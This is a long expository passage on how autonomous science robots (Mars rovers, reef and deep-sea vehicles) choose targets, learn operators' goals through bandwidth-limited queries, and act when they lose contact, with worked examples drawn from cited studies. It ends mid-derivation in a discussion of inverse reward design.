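1. The rover photographs its new surroundings with a wide-angle camera.
2. The software looks for closed outlines that stand out from the ground, and treats each one as a possible rock.
3. It measures properties such as size, shape, brightness and distance, and rejects candidates that the instrument can't use.
4. It ranks the rest by how well they match a profile that the scientists wrote beforehand.
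5. It points the instrument at the best match and takes the measurement. On Curiosity the instrument is ChemCam, which fires a laser at the rock and identifies its elements from the light of the glowing gas.

A simple profile could be a weighted sum. Suppose the scientists want pale rocks and, to a lesser extent, large ones. With brightness $b$ and size $z$ on scales from 0 to 1, the score might be

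$$S = 0.7\,b + 0.3\,z.$$

A pale, smallish rock with $b = 0.9$ and $z = 0.4$ scores 0.75. A big, dark meteorite with $b = 0.1$ and $z = 0.9$ scores 0.34, so the rover targets the pale rock. If there is time for only one measurement, it skips the meteorite, which any geologist looking at the picture would probably have picked.

AEGIS also has a more modest use, helping operators hit targets they have already chosen. When they aim at a narrow mineral vein and miss it slightly, the software can find the vein in a close-up picture and correct the aim.

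The best evidence for AEGIS comes from 2.5 kilometres of Curiosity's driving through unexplored terrain. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that the software selected the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected from untargeted shots. All the observations yielded usable chemical data.

This strong result shows that a description written beforehand can work in a new place if the desired material still looks the same there. But the 93% match with the scientists' stated preference measures only how well the software followed its proxy objective, not how often the most valuable rock in view was of some other kind.

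Two of Curiosity's AEGIS targets were far more interesting than the profile could have predicted. One had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, and the other was unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. The camera can't detect chlorine, so the software had chosen the first rock by its appearance. Scientists recognised what the readings meant and began follow-up campaigns.

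So a preset profile can lead to a discovery it doesn't describe. This is more likely if the instrument measures something the profile leaves out and people see the readings while the rover is still nearby. In *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks*, Roger Wiens, the lead scientist for Perseverance's SuperCam laser instrument, says that when the team chooses the targets, the rover normally measures them the next day, but with AEGIS it can take measurements right after a drive. The team may then learn of an unusual composition before the rover moves on.

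On the hypothetical reef, a similar system might miss the bacterial mat. Coral has clear outlines, but a smooth mat that fades into the sand may have none. The software would then never list the mat as a candidate for scoring, so adding "bacterial mat" to the profile wouldn't help.

### Stating a question instead of a target

A scientist usually wants a particular kind of rock because of what it could reveal. In *An Approach to Autonomous Science by Modeling Geological Knowledge in a Bayesian Framework* (2017), Arora, Fitch and Sukkarieh put some of that reasoning on board the robot. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. Some variables are things the robot can observe, and another is the hidden fact the scientist wants to know.

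Suppose a biologist wants to find places where gas seeps through the sea floor, and believes that one spot in ten is a seep. Bacterial mats cover 80% of seeps and 5% of other spots. If the robot sees a mat, the probability of a seep rises to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = 0.64.$$

If the robot sees no mat, the probability of a seep falls to about 2%. The robot can therefore work out how useful a photograph would be before taking it. A photograph would reduce its uncertainty about the seep from 0.47 bits to 0.26 bits on average, a reduction of about 0.21 bits. The planner can compare that with the expected reduction from other readings and with the time and energy each one takes.

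There are too many sequences of moves and readings to check them all. Arora and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. Their planner did better than the alternatives in simulations of a Mars mission. They also had a real rover, Continuum, plan and carry out a science mission on its own in a Mars-like test area.

A robot with this network can choose a dull-looking patch of ground over a striking one if it expects to learn more from the dull one. AEGIS can't do that with a profile based on appearance. But the calculation depends on the scientist's diagram. If no arrow connects coral to seeps, the robot assigns zero bits of information to a photograph of dying coral, even if the biologist would have valued it.

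Ayton's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Query-Driven Adaptive Sampling* (2022), deals with the cost of building a new planner for every kind of question. Scientists state what they want to know in a formal language, and one planning method, again based on Monte Carlo tree search, can work on any question written in it. (Ayton calls these questions "queries", though they go from the scientist to the robot.)

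The question a robot is given matters because a robot that tries to learn as much as possible may learn the wrong things. Suppose a photograph would provide eight bits of information by showing whether each of eight patches is coral or sand, with even odds for each. A methane reading would show whether there is a seep nearby, which is at most one bit. A robot that counts all information equally would take the photograph. If it were asked about the seep, it would take the methane reading instead.

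Ayton compared the two approaches in a search for hydrocarbon seeps and in a fire-escape scenario, and planning for the question did better in both. The thesis also proves that questions in the language can't give a robot a reason to avoid information, though other objectives can. For example, if a mission succeeded as long as the robot stayed 90% confident that there was no seep, a robot that began with that confidence would do best to measure nothing.

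The thesis partly addresses the problem of an incomplete diagram as well. Experts can state which quantities influence which, and software can use data to learn connections they left out. It might learn, for example, that methane and water temperature are related. But it can only connect quantities already in the model, and the biologist looking for seeps may not have included coral disease.

### A robot that looks for surprises

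Girdhar and Dudek, in *Modeling Curiosity in a Mobile Robot for Long-Term Autonomous Exploration and Monitoring* (2016), removed the need to say anything about the site. Their robot uses the same kind of topic model as the scene maps, and heads for places that the model explains badly. The measure is perplexity. For a picture with $n$ visual words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i)\right),$$

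where $P(w_i)$ is the probability the model gave to each word.

If the model gives every word in a picture of sand a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives half the words in a picture of the coral pillar a probability of 1 in 20 and the other half only 1 in 2,000, the perplexity is 200, so the robot turns towards the pillar that the lawnmower survey passed by. A robot with this rule might well have found the bacterial mat too, since it doesn't have to be programmed to look for mats.

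In simulated missions with aerial and underwater images, paths that favoured high perplexity produced better models of the terrain. Girdhar and Dudek also ran the method on Aqua, a swimming robot, which explored the sea floor and inspected a coral reef without prior training. These tests support using curiosity to learn what kinds of things a site contains, but they don't measure whether a scientist would have wanted the pictures.

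A robot's interest in the pillar would also fade as its model improved. Once the unfamiliar words had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would fall to about 32, not much above that of sand. The robot would then leave, even if a biologist still wanted to count the fish.

Aqua also followed divers, which makes sense because a diver looks like nothing else on a reef. Girdhar and Dudek count this among the robot's abilities, and it would be useful for staying with a dive team. A biologist studying coral would want the robot to stop following divers, but could not tell it that they are not interesting, because the rule takes no input from the operator.

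## Can the robot learn the goal by asking during the mission?

An operator with a working modem could stop the robot from following divers. The robot would send a picture of a diver, the operator would reply "not interesting", and the robot would lower its estimate of such pictures' value. Jamieson and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot should learn its whole reward model this way, starting with no labels if necessary. Each label is a single bit, so the pictures sent to the ship make up nearly all of the traffic.

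The robot can only send the operator an image and ask whether it is interesting. Questions that use less bandwidth were considered but ruled out. The operator can't judge a scene from its topic numbers, and can't tell the robot which way to go because they have seen less of the site than the robot has.

### Travel, ask, refit, replan

In their POMDP, where the hidden part of the state is the operator's opinion of pictures they have not seen, the robot's actions are short straight moves and its observations are images and labels. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. At the start, the robot may know nothing except its own position. It then repeats five steps:

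1. It moves along its current path and takes a picture.
2. It converts the picture into a semantic representation $z$, and updates a map that predicts $z$ for places it has not visited.
3. If a label has arrived, it adds the label to its training data and refits the reward model.
4. It generates possible paths, adds up the predicted reward along each, and switches to the best one.
5. If it is not waiting for a label, it picks an unlabelled picture and sends it.

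The map in the second step works because neighbouring patches of seabed tend to be alike. A robot that has just entered a sponge field can reasonably predict more sponges ahead. Predicting the pixels of the next photograph would take far too much computation.

The reward model in the experiments was a logistic regression, which gives each number in $z$ a weight and squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1:

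$$g(z;\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_0 + \theta_1 z_1 + \dots + \theta_d z_d)}}$$

Training finds the weights with the lowest total cross-entropy loss on the labelled pictures. For each picture, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the operator's answer. If the model assigns "interesting" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 if the operator answers "interesting" and 2.3 if the operator answers "dull".

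The number of labels this model needs grows roughly in proportion to $d$, the number of values in $z$. With a thousand values per picture and 90 labels, many different sets of weights would fit every label but give different predictions for the next picture. Jamieson and colleagues cite work in which learning a reward from natural images took hundreds of queries. They prefer topic models partly because the number of topics grows with the logarithm of the number of images, while the number of labels grows in proportion to the number of images. The reef robot gets one label for every 320 pictures. If the number of topics were exactly the natural logarithm of the number of pictures, labels would outnumber topics after about 2,500 pictures, or 42 minutes into the dive.

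A simple model also limits what the robot can learn. Suppose the biologist wants pictures of the line where living coral meets dead coral, and finds either one dull on its own. A picture that is half living and half dead has a weighted sum halfway between the sums for the two pure scenes, so a logistic regression on topic shares can never score the boundary above both, however many labels it gets. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) similarly found that the reward model's flexibility limited how much well-chosen queries could achieve in a simulated human–robot system.

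### Five ways to choose the picture

Jamieson and colleagues describe several rules for choosing which picture to send. Two of them do not depend on what the pictures show. Random selection gives every unlabelled picture the same chance of being sent, and uniform selection sends every $n$th picture, with $n$ set by the bandwidth.

The entropy rule sends the picture whose label the model is least sure of. If $g$ is the predicted chance that the operator will say "interesting", the entropy is

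$$H(g) = -g\log_2 g - (1-g)\log_2(1-g),$$

which is highest, at one bit, when $g$ is 0.5. But an uncertain picture isn't always a useful one to ask about, because its label may barely change the model. The information gain rule therefore subtracts the entropy the robot expects to be left with after the answer. Write $D$ for the labels so far and $D_y$ for the same labels plus the answer $y$ to the new query. Then

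$$h_{\text{Info}}(z) = H\big(g_D(z)\big) - \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(y)\, H\big(g_{D_y}(z)\big).$$

The regret rule, which was new in 2020, measures whether the answer would change the robot's route. Let $\tau_D$ be the path that looks best with the current labels, and $R_D(\tau)$ the reward that those labels predict for a path $\tau$. The rule picks the image with the highest value of

$$h_{\text{Regret}}(z) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(y)\,\Big[R_{D_y}(\tau_{D_y}) - R_{D_y}(\tau_D)\Big].$$

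The bracketed term is the reward the robot would lose by staying on its old path if the answer is $y$. When neither answer would change the path, the value is zero.

Suppose a deep-sea robot can take one of two paths. Path A crosses ten map cells of sponges, each with a predicted interest of 0.6, and path B crosses ten cells of nodules (lumps of metal-rich rock), each with a predicted interest of 0.5. The totals are 6 and 5, so the robot plans to take path A.

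A label for a nodule picture would move the nodule estimate to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If the estimate rises to 0.9, path B is worth 9 and the robot gains 3 by switching from path A. If it falls to 0.1, the robot stays on A and gains nothing. The expected gain is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

A label for a sponge picture would move the sponge estimate to 0.9 with probability 0.6, or to 0.15 with probability 0.4. If the estimate rises to 0.9, the robot stays on A. If it falls to 0.15, A is worth only 1.5, so switching to B gains 3.5. The expected gain from the label is 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4.

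The robot also has a picture of rippled sand, which the model rates at 0.5 and which lies on neither path. If a label would move that estimate as far as it moves the nodule estimate, the scores are:

| Picture | Predicted interest | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Sponges | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
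| Rippled sand | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |

Entropy and information gain both rank the sand equal to the nodules and above the sponges. With telemetry taking up half the link, a robot using either measure could spend 320 seconds sending a picture whose label would not change where the robot goes next.

### The value of an answer

The regret rule calculates what decision theorists call the expected value of information. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, defines this value for a query as the average improvement from choosing again after the answer, compared with keeping the original choice. It can never be negative, since the agent is free to ignore the answer. As an example of a badly chosen question, Cohn describes a program that recommends housing in Boston and asks how the customer feels about high altitudes. The program may be very unsure of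 the answer, but no home in Boston is high enough for it to matter.

The drawback is the amount of computation. For each candidate picture, the robot has to refit the reward model and replan twice, once with a temporary "interesting" label and once with a temporary "dull" label. Halfway through an eight-hour dive, the reef robot has about 14,400 pictures, so choosing one query would take nearly 28,800 rounds of refitting and replanning. To finish in the 320 seconds the modem takes to send the previous picture, it would have to run 90 rounds a second. Cohn suggests first making a shortlist of the queries that would reduce uncertainty most, then calculating the full value only for those. On a reef, a shortlist with one picture per topic might be enough.

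Cohn also worked out the best question an agent could ask if the only limit were a fixed number of possible answers. When the agent can ask only once, the best question asks the person to choose between courses of action, such as "path A or path B?" The reef operator can't answer that, because they have seen neither path. Cohn's method is to find this ideal question first, then look among the questions the agent can ask for the one whose answer would best predict the answer to the ideal question.

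In the example, the nodule picture settles the choice between paths A and B. Whatever the operator thinks of sponges, path B is at least as good as A if nodules turn out to be worth 0.9, and A is better if they turn out to be worth 0.1. A "dull" label for sponges would leave the choice less certain, since path B could still be worth 9 or 1.

### What 69,120 simulated missions showed

Jamieson and colleagues compared the random, uniform, information gain and regret rules in two sets of simulations. The first used 30 artificial maps of 100 by 100 cells, made by dividing a square into regions, giving each a topic, and blending the topics near the borders. The second used one map, based on an expert's annotations of a coral reef near Kahoʻolawe, Hawaii, with 30 different sets of operator interests.

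Each simulated robot began with no labels and moved one cell per step for 300 steps. The team varied the delay between sending a picture and receiving its label to represent bandwidth. They ran 1,080 missions for each combination of map set, rule and delay, for a total of 69,120.

The regret rule collected at least as much reward as every other rule at every bandwidth, and up to 17% more than the next best. However, its final model of the operator's interests across the whole map was less accurate than the one information gain produced. This is expected, because the regret rule doesn't ask about places the robot isn't likely to go. A team that wants a good reward model for next year's dive might therefore be better off with information gain.

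The choice of rule mattered most at intermediate bandwidths. If labels arrive almost as fast as pictures, the robot gets nearly every picture labelled and has few choices to make. If only two or three labels arrive in 300 steps, the mission is nearly over before the robot has learned anything useful.

The reef robot is hard to place on this scale. Its 90 labels, spread over a simulated mission of 300 steps, would be one every three or four steps, which is a high rate. But they cover only 0.3% of its 28,800 pictures, and at that rate a simulated robot would get about one label in its whole mission. The number of labels is probably the better guide because many of the pictures overlap, but the simulations can't confirm this.

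Robots that adapted their route also beat preset back-and-forth paths, by up to 29.7% at very low bandwidth and up to 230% at high bandwidth. But the preset path was a weak baseline, because 300 steps cover at most 3% of a map with 10,000 cells. It collected roughly whatever its small patch contained. On a site small enough to cover completely, the preset path would eventually photograph everything.

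The regret rule also values an answer as if it arrived at once, which it doesn't on a slow link. The simulated robot planned 25 steps ahead, so if a label takes 40 steps to arrive, the robot has already travelled past the choice it asked about. The rule still did as well as the others at low bandwidth, perhaps because similar choices came up again later, which might not happen on a reef where each kind of seabed occurs only once.

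### When one answer changes nothing but two would

Valuing one answer at a time can also make a useful query look worthless. Suppose the robot has four labels for nodules, two "interesting" and two "dull", and uses the fraction labeled "interesting" as its estimate. Path B is worth 5 and path A is still worth 6. One more label would move the estimate to 3/5 or 2/5, making path B worth 6 or 4. Neither is better than path A, so the regret rule scores the query at zero.

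Two more "interesting" labels would raise the estimate to 4/6 and make path B worth 6.7 interesting pictures. The chance of getting both is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the pair of queries is worth about 0.2 interesting pictures on this one choice. If the robot will face the same choice 30 times before recovery, the pair could be worth about 6. The regret rule leaves out this added value because it includes only one answer and the current set of paths.

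A method from the same group counts the reward up to the end of the mission. *Finding the Optimal Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off Online through Bayesian Risk Estimation and Minimization*, a 2023 preprint by Jamieson, How and Girdhar, divides the reward an agent can expect to miss into three parts. Its example is ten bets on a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone who always bets on the same side would win 5 on average, someone who knew the bias would win 7.5 on average, and someone who could foresee every flip would win all 10.

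The gap between 7.5 and 10 is aleatoric risk, which comes from chance, so learning cannot remove it. The gap between 5 and 7.5 is epistemic risk, which comes from not knowing the bias. Process risk compares the agent's strategy with the best plan it could have fixed at the start, and it is negative if the agent does better by learning as it goes. Suppose the agent bets on the first flip, then bets the other nine on whichever side came up. It wins 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5 on average, so its process risk is 5 − 6.5 = −1.5.

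For each action $a$, their basic algorithm calculates

$$\text{process risk}(a) = \text{immediate risk}(a) - \gamma \times \text{value of information}(a)$$

and takes the action with the lowest result. Immediate risk is what the action costs compared with carrying on as planned. A useful shortcut follows from the theory: the robot can skip any query that would cost more than perfect knowledge of the hidden facts would be worth.

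The coin example also shows why asking early is more useful. Seeing one flip is worth 1.5 with nine bets left, but only 0.17 with one bet left. Likewise, the same label about nodules is worth much more in the first hour of a dive than in the last.

The basic algorithm still considers only the next action when it calculates the value of information. An extended version adds the long-term value of what each action reveals, and it provably approaches the best possible strategy if the hidden facts can be learned. In the preprint's tests, none of which involved a robot, these algorithms matched or beat the leading methods on standard problems such as setting prices and choosing between treatments in a clinical trial.

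Jamieson's 2024 thesis applied the approach to reef surveys. Several robots map types of habitat, then send images as queries to learn which types contain the most targets, such as a particular animal. In simulations on maps of real reefs with real targets, the robots found 25 to 75% more targets than baseline surveys. The thesis also changed the reward model and the planner, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the gain came from valuing queries better.

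The thesis also gives the robots a way to match their maps, so that "topic 9" means the same habitat to all of them. One label could then inform the whole team, so each robot wouldn't need its own answers. This matters because, as Jamieson notes, the link allows only a few queries per mission.

### Questions that cost something, and answers that are wrong

The 2020 paper assumes in a footnote that queries carry no penalty and that the robot can send them while it does other things. This is reasonable when a relay vehicle overhead keeps the link open, but much less so when the robot has to swim back into range.

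Later planners include a penalty for asking. *MIGU* (2026), which plans for robots that handle objects, subtracts this penalty from the value the robot expects after the answer. The robot asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now. In the nodule example, no query is worth sending if the robot could have taken two interesting pictures in the time it would spend swimming back into range. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a simpler test, in which the robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds the penalty for interrupting. That penalty is high just after a question and falls with time, so the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row.

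*IG-MCTS* (2025) treats sending a message as an action that competes with movement. Jois (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Task Directed Exploration and Planning in Unknown Environments*, uses one measure of the value of information to decide both where to explore and when to ask a person, though so far only in simulation. A single measure is useful on the reef because the robot can answer some questions itself. It could go closer to find out whether a dark patch is bacterial mat or shadow, but only the operator can tell it whether they want pictures of mats.

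The 2020 simulations also assumed that each label correctly reported what the simulated operator wanted. Two map cells with identical topics could still get different labels, because the software drew the operator's interest in each cell at random, with odds set by the cell's topics.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, drop both assumptions for a robot arm that has just failed at a task. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair costs 11 including the correction, and a question costs 3. The simulated person answers correctly 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time, and is wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected costs are

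$$\text{act: } 11 - 10p, \qquad \text{ask: } 6 - 1.5p.$$

Asking is better when $p$ is below about 0.59. If a question took 6 units, the threshold would fall to 0.24, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

An operator as unreliable as this would reduce the value of the nodule query from 1.5 to about 1.1. The robot would get a clear "interesting" 42.5% of the time, and that answer would be correct about 94% of the time, so the nodule estimate would rise to 0.85 instead of 0.9. Asking is therefore less useful when labels are imperfect, but still useful if the robot has a rough estimate of the operator's error rate. The logistic regression in the 2020 method has no setting for that error rate and treats every label as true.

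The link can also lose the robot's question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for choosing both what to ask about and the format of the question, taking into account how demanding each format is and how likely it is to get a reply. For the reef robot, the format could be the size of the picture it sends. If one 192-byte packet in a hundred went missing, a 3.6-kilobyte preview would arrive complete at the first attempt about 83% of the time, compared with 35% for a 20-kilobyte photograph. The preview would be the better query if the operator only had to recognise a sponge, but perhaps not if they had to spot disease on a coral.

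### The nearest thing to a sea trial

Engineers have tried the communication part of this scheme at sea. *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey* (Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues) reports five dives in 2022 with *Nereid Under Ice*, the vehicle with the hair-thin optical fibre. On one dive, the team was looking for sunken cars. The vehicle mapped the seabed by sonar from 30 metres above it and sent the ship a coarse map by acoustic modem, then added detail.

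The ship was too far to one side for the signal to get through well, so the map that arrived during the survey was too poor to use. The vehicle had to move closer to the ship to send a better one. The cars did not show up on the map until its cells shrank to two metres wide, and they were easy to tell from noise only at one metre.

The operators then ordered a camera survey across one of the suspicious bumps. They guessed from the time which picture should show the car and requested it. They saw a hint of something in the corner, so they worked backwards through earlier pictures until they found the car. A recognisable preview took about 3.6 kilobytes and 40 seconds, compared with 21 kilobytes for the full picture. One requested picture never arrived, probably because of a software bug.

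This is good evidence that an operator can change a robot's task mid-dive in response to what arrives by modem. Previews that small would also let the reef robot send nearly 500 pictures instead of 90. But the vehicle was also connected by fibre, which pilots used to steer it during part of the dive. And people chose which pictures to look at, which was possible because they already knew they were looking for a car.

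Automatic selection has had a more limited test. According to NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Ocean Co-Exploration Through Advanced Human-Robot Interaction*, the same project ran software that sorts habitats and picks representative images for a person to review, but only on a replay of data Sentry had collected. On a real dive, Sentry picked out chemical readings that suggested hydrothermal activity and reported them to the ship, but the engineers had told it what to look for.

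CUREE's reef expeditions from 2022 to 2024 didn't test queries either. Ocean Science & Technology lists the robot's four behaviours as visual fish surveys, acoustic mapping, homing in on sounds and tracking particular species. All run without an operator's labels. The published tests of the regret rule and of Jamieson's later method are simulations, so nobody has yet measured what either would add on a real dive with a biologist who may get tired or change their mind.

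### One good label at the start

The WHOI group's latest work requires much less from the operator. In *Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling* (Chen, Manderson and colleagues, 2026), the operator steers the robot around the site until they see a coral they want, then clicks on a few patches of it in one picture. The robot does the rest of the survey alone.

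The software divides each picture into 1,369 patches and uses DINOv2, a vision model trained on many unlabelled images, to describe each patch as a list of numbers. A patch in a new picture counts as the target if its numbers are similar enough to those of a patch the operator clicked. The software also stores samples of the other patches in pictures with the target. A rare coral tends to grow in particular surroundings, so the robot can follow these surroundings when the coral is out of sight.

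A click carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Choosing one patch out of 1,369 conveys up to 10.4 bits and shows the robot which part of the picture the operator cares about. If the operator only labeled the picture "interesting", the robot would have to work out whether the operator meant the sea fan, the rock under it or the fish behind it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on about 4,000 real pictures from two 20-metre-square sites in the US Virgin Islands, with simulated movement. At one site, a species of sea fan grew mostly on one side. The robot photographed 75% of the sea fans there in about half the time a complete back-and-forth survey took. At the other site, the sea fans were spread more evenly, and the complete survey found more of them in the end. The results varied little with the choice of starting picture.

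This looks more practical than 90 separate queries for an operator who can recognise the target at the start of the dive. However, Chen and colleagues did not test their method against the 2020 one, and they list a comparison with planners of that kind as future work. Their robot also has no procedure for asking whether the operator would now want something else, for example if it swims over a band of dying coral an hour later.

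### What the robot doesn't think to ask

A robot that asks questions can have the same blind spot if it starts with a bad reward model. The 2020 simulations didn't test this because they began with no labels. Suppose a model trained on last year's reef gives bacterial mat a score of 0.05, and a path over ten cells of mat competes with path A, which is worth 6. If one "interesting" label could raise the score to 0.9, the mat path would be worth 9, or 3 more than path A. But the model gives that answer only a 1 in 20 chance, so the query is worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, a tenth as much as the nodule query. In practice, one new label would hardly shift a model trained on thousands of old ones, so the mat query would be worth even less.

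The regret rule calculates the value of an answer using the same reward model that the answer is supposed to correct. The rule works well when the model's uncertainty is high, but poorly when the model assigns high confidence to wrong predictions, often because of unrepresentative data. Starting with no labels may therefore be safer than starting with many labels from an unrepresentative reef.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) offers a partial remedy. People can attend to only so much when they teach a robot, so they teach some features of a task better than others. The robot in this paper asks about the features it was taught badly, and briefly explains what the person should look at when answering. In simulation, targeting the questions this way beat standard methods by up to 30.8% when the number of queries was small. In a study with human participants, the targeting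 and the explanations each helped, and helped more together. On the reef, an explanation such as "look at the texture, not the colour" would add only a few dozen bytes to a picture. But the method deals with features that the person taught poorly, so it doesn't cover a habitat that nobody taught the robot about because no one on the ship had seen it.

Labels can also go out of date. If the biologist has labelled 60 pictures for a fish count and then becomes interested in dying coral, the reward model still gives each old label the same weight as each new one. The robot could discard the old labels, but then it would have to learn the new goal with the 30 queries it has left.

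Some pictures matter to the operator even though they would not change the route. If the robot passes a shipwreck and its map predicts no others nearby, a label for the wreck can't make any path look better, so the picture scores zero under the regret rule. The robot has already collected its one point of reward and carries on. The operator would probably have stopped the survey to look at the wreck, but they won't see the picture until the robot is back on deck. The team could reserve ten of the 90 pictures for whatever fits the robot's topic model worst, but labels for ten other pictures might have improved its route.

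## What should the robot do when nobody can answer?

The reef robot waits minutes for an answer, a vehicle on Sentry's schedule may wait six hours, and a rover behind the Sun may wait 18 days. A robot that is unsure what its operator wants can carry on, take an action it can undo, collect data for a later decision, wait, or go back to where it can communicate.

### The price of waiting

Suppose a robot on the sea floor puts the chance that its next planned action is a mistake at 20%. A mistake costs 50 units of reward, each idle hour costs 1, and the operator can answer in 12 hours. Acting now costs 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average and waiting costs 12, so the robot should act. If $p$ is the chance of a mistake, $L$ the loss it causes, $c$ the hourly cost of waiting and $d$ the delay in hours, the robot should act when

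$$pL < cd.$$

Here the two sides are equal at 10 hours. A robot that could get its answer in six hours should wait for it.

This assumes that the answer arrives on time and is right. If contacts are six hours apart and each one fails half the time, the average wait is 12 hours, and the robot should act instead of waiting. If there is still a 5% chance of a mistake after the operator has answered, the expected loss from waiting rises by another 2.5. Some opportunities also expire before an answer can arrive. If a school of fish will be gone in ten minutes, waiting 12 hours for permission to follow it has the same result as deciding not to follow it.

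To compare all five options, suppose also that:

- the robot could do a version of the task that costs 1 unit in lost work and 20 units to undo if it turns out to be wrong;
- an hour's closer inspection would cut the chance of a mistake to 10%, and leave pictures for the operator to look at later;
- going back into range and exchanging messages would take eight hours.

| Option | Average cost if a mistake costs 50 | Average cost if a mistake costs 5,000 |
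|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 1,000 |
| Take a reversible action | 5 | 5 |
| Inspect for an hour, then continue | 6 | 501 |
| Wait 12 hours | 12 | 12 |
| Return to contact | 8 | 8 |

The right-hand column could describe a mistake that breaks a coral. Continuing is better than waiting when the penalty for a mistake is 50, but far worse with the larger penalty in this column. With that penalty, the robot should wait 12 hours even if the chance of a mistake is only 0.3%. The reversible action has the same value in both columns because it never puts the coral at risk. If it was the wrong choice, the operator can correct it at the next contact.

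The hard part is estimating the chance of a mistake, put at 20% here. A reward model trained on the wrong reef may put it at 1%, and then the robot will carry on in almost every case.

### Safe modes and lost-link rules

Engineers usually choose a default action before departure, triggered by an event the machine can detect, rather than leave this calculation to the machine.

After a serious fault, a spacecraft usually enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work, keeps itself powered and warm, points itself so that it can receive signals from Earth, and waits. Losing a few days of science is much less serious than losing the spacecraft. Engineers make exceptions when waiting would do more harm than continuing. A spacecraft that misses the engine burn that puts it into orbit may never get another chance, so engineers program it to continue the burn through many kinds of fault.

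Silence can be a sign that the robot's receiver has failed. Many spacecraft carry a timer that restarts with every command from Earth, and if it runs out, the software switches to the spare receiver. The timer also runs out when the receiver works but operators haven't sent anything. In April 1978, the Voyager 2 team went about a week without sending a command, and the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver although the main one still worked. The backup turned out to be faulty.

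Underwater vehicles commonly abort a dive by dropping a weight and floating to the surface. The trigger may be a leak, a low battery, excessive depth or a time limit. Surfacing is a poor default where the surface is more dangerous than staying submerged, as Lindzey says it is for Sentry. It is useless under ice, where a vehicle such as *Nereid Under Ice* has to head for open water instead.

All these rules protect the machine. A robot that is counting fish may swim past a band of dying coral. If it has no leak and a healthy battery, nothing triggers the default, so it keeps counting.

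Armed systems also need a rule about goals, because a weapon that loses contact with its operator may attack something the operator never chose. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. A 2012 US Department of Defense policy required those on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not select new targets themselves if they lost contact.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version) has no separate rule for lost contact. It lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes of failure, a list that Human Rights Watch (2023) traces back to the earlier edition. Its closest rule is a general requirement that a weapon complete an engagement within limits of time, area and other conditions that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from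 the operator before continuing. A weapon that loses its link may therefore continue while it is still within those limits, but otherwise it can only end the engagement.

The old restriction also still applies indirectly. A weapon intended to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and senior officials must approve most weapons with such a mode before development and again before use. The exceptions are mainly certain supervised defences and non-lethal systems. The Department of Defense adds that minimising failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a reef robot.

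A newer edition may already have replaced the 2023 directive. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that.

Militaries are under pressure to let weapons do more without a link. According to CSIS, most of today's uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose contact. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists operation with degraded or blocked communications as an expected benefit of autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam a link, so if a machine always stops when its link fails, the enemy can decide when it stops. Nobody is trying to jam the link on the reef, so waiting is a safer default there.

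### Treating the written goal as evidence

A robot needs some way to notice when its goal may not suit its surroundings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because her test maps contain none. When the robot later meets lava, it drives in because its instructions include no penalty for doing so.

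Their remedy is to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants in the situations she had in mind. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so the fact that she left the penalty out is not evidence that lava is harmless.

In the mathematics, a route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and a reward function is a list of weights $w$ on those features. Alice's true weights are $w^*$, the weights she wrote down are $\tilde w$, and $\tilde M$ is the situation she had in mind. She is more likely to write weights that lead to good results there:

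$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features the robot would collect in $\tilde M$ by following $\tilde w$. The number $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at writing rewards. At zero she writes them at random. Bayes' rule then turns this round, to give a probability for each possible set of true weights:

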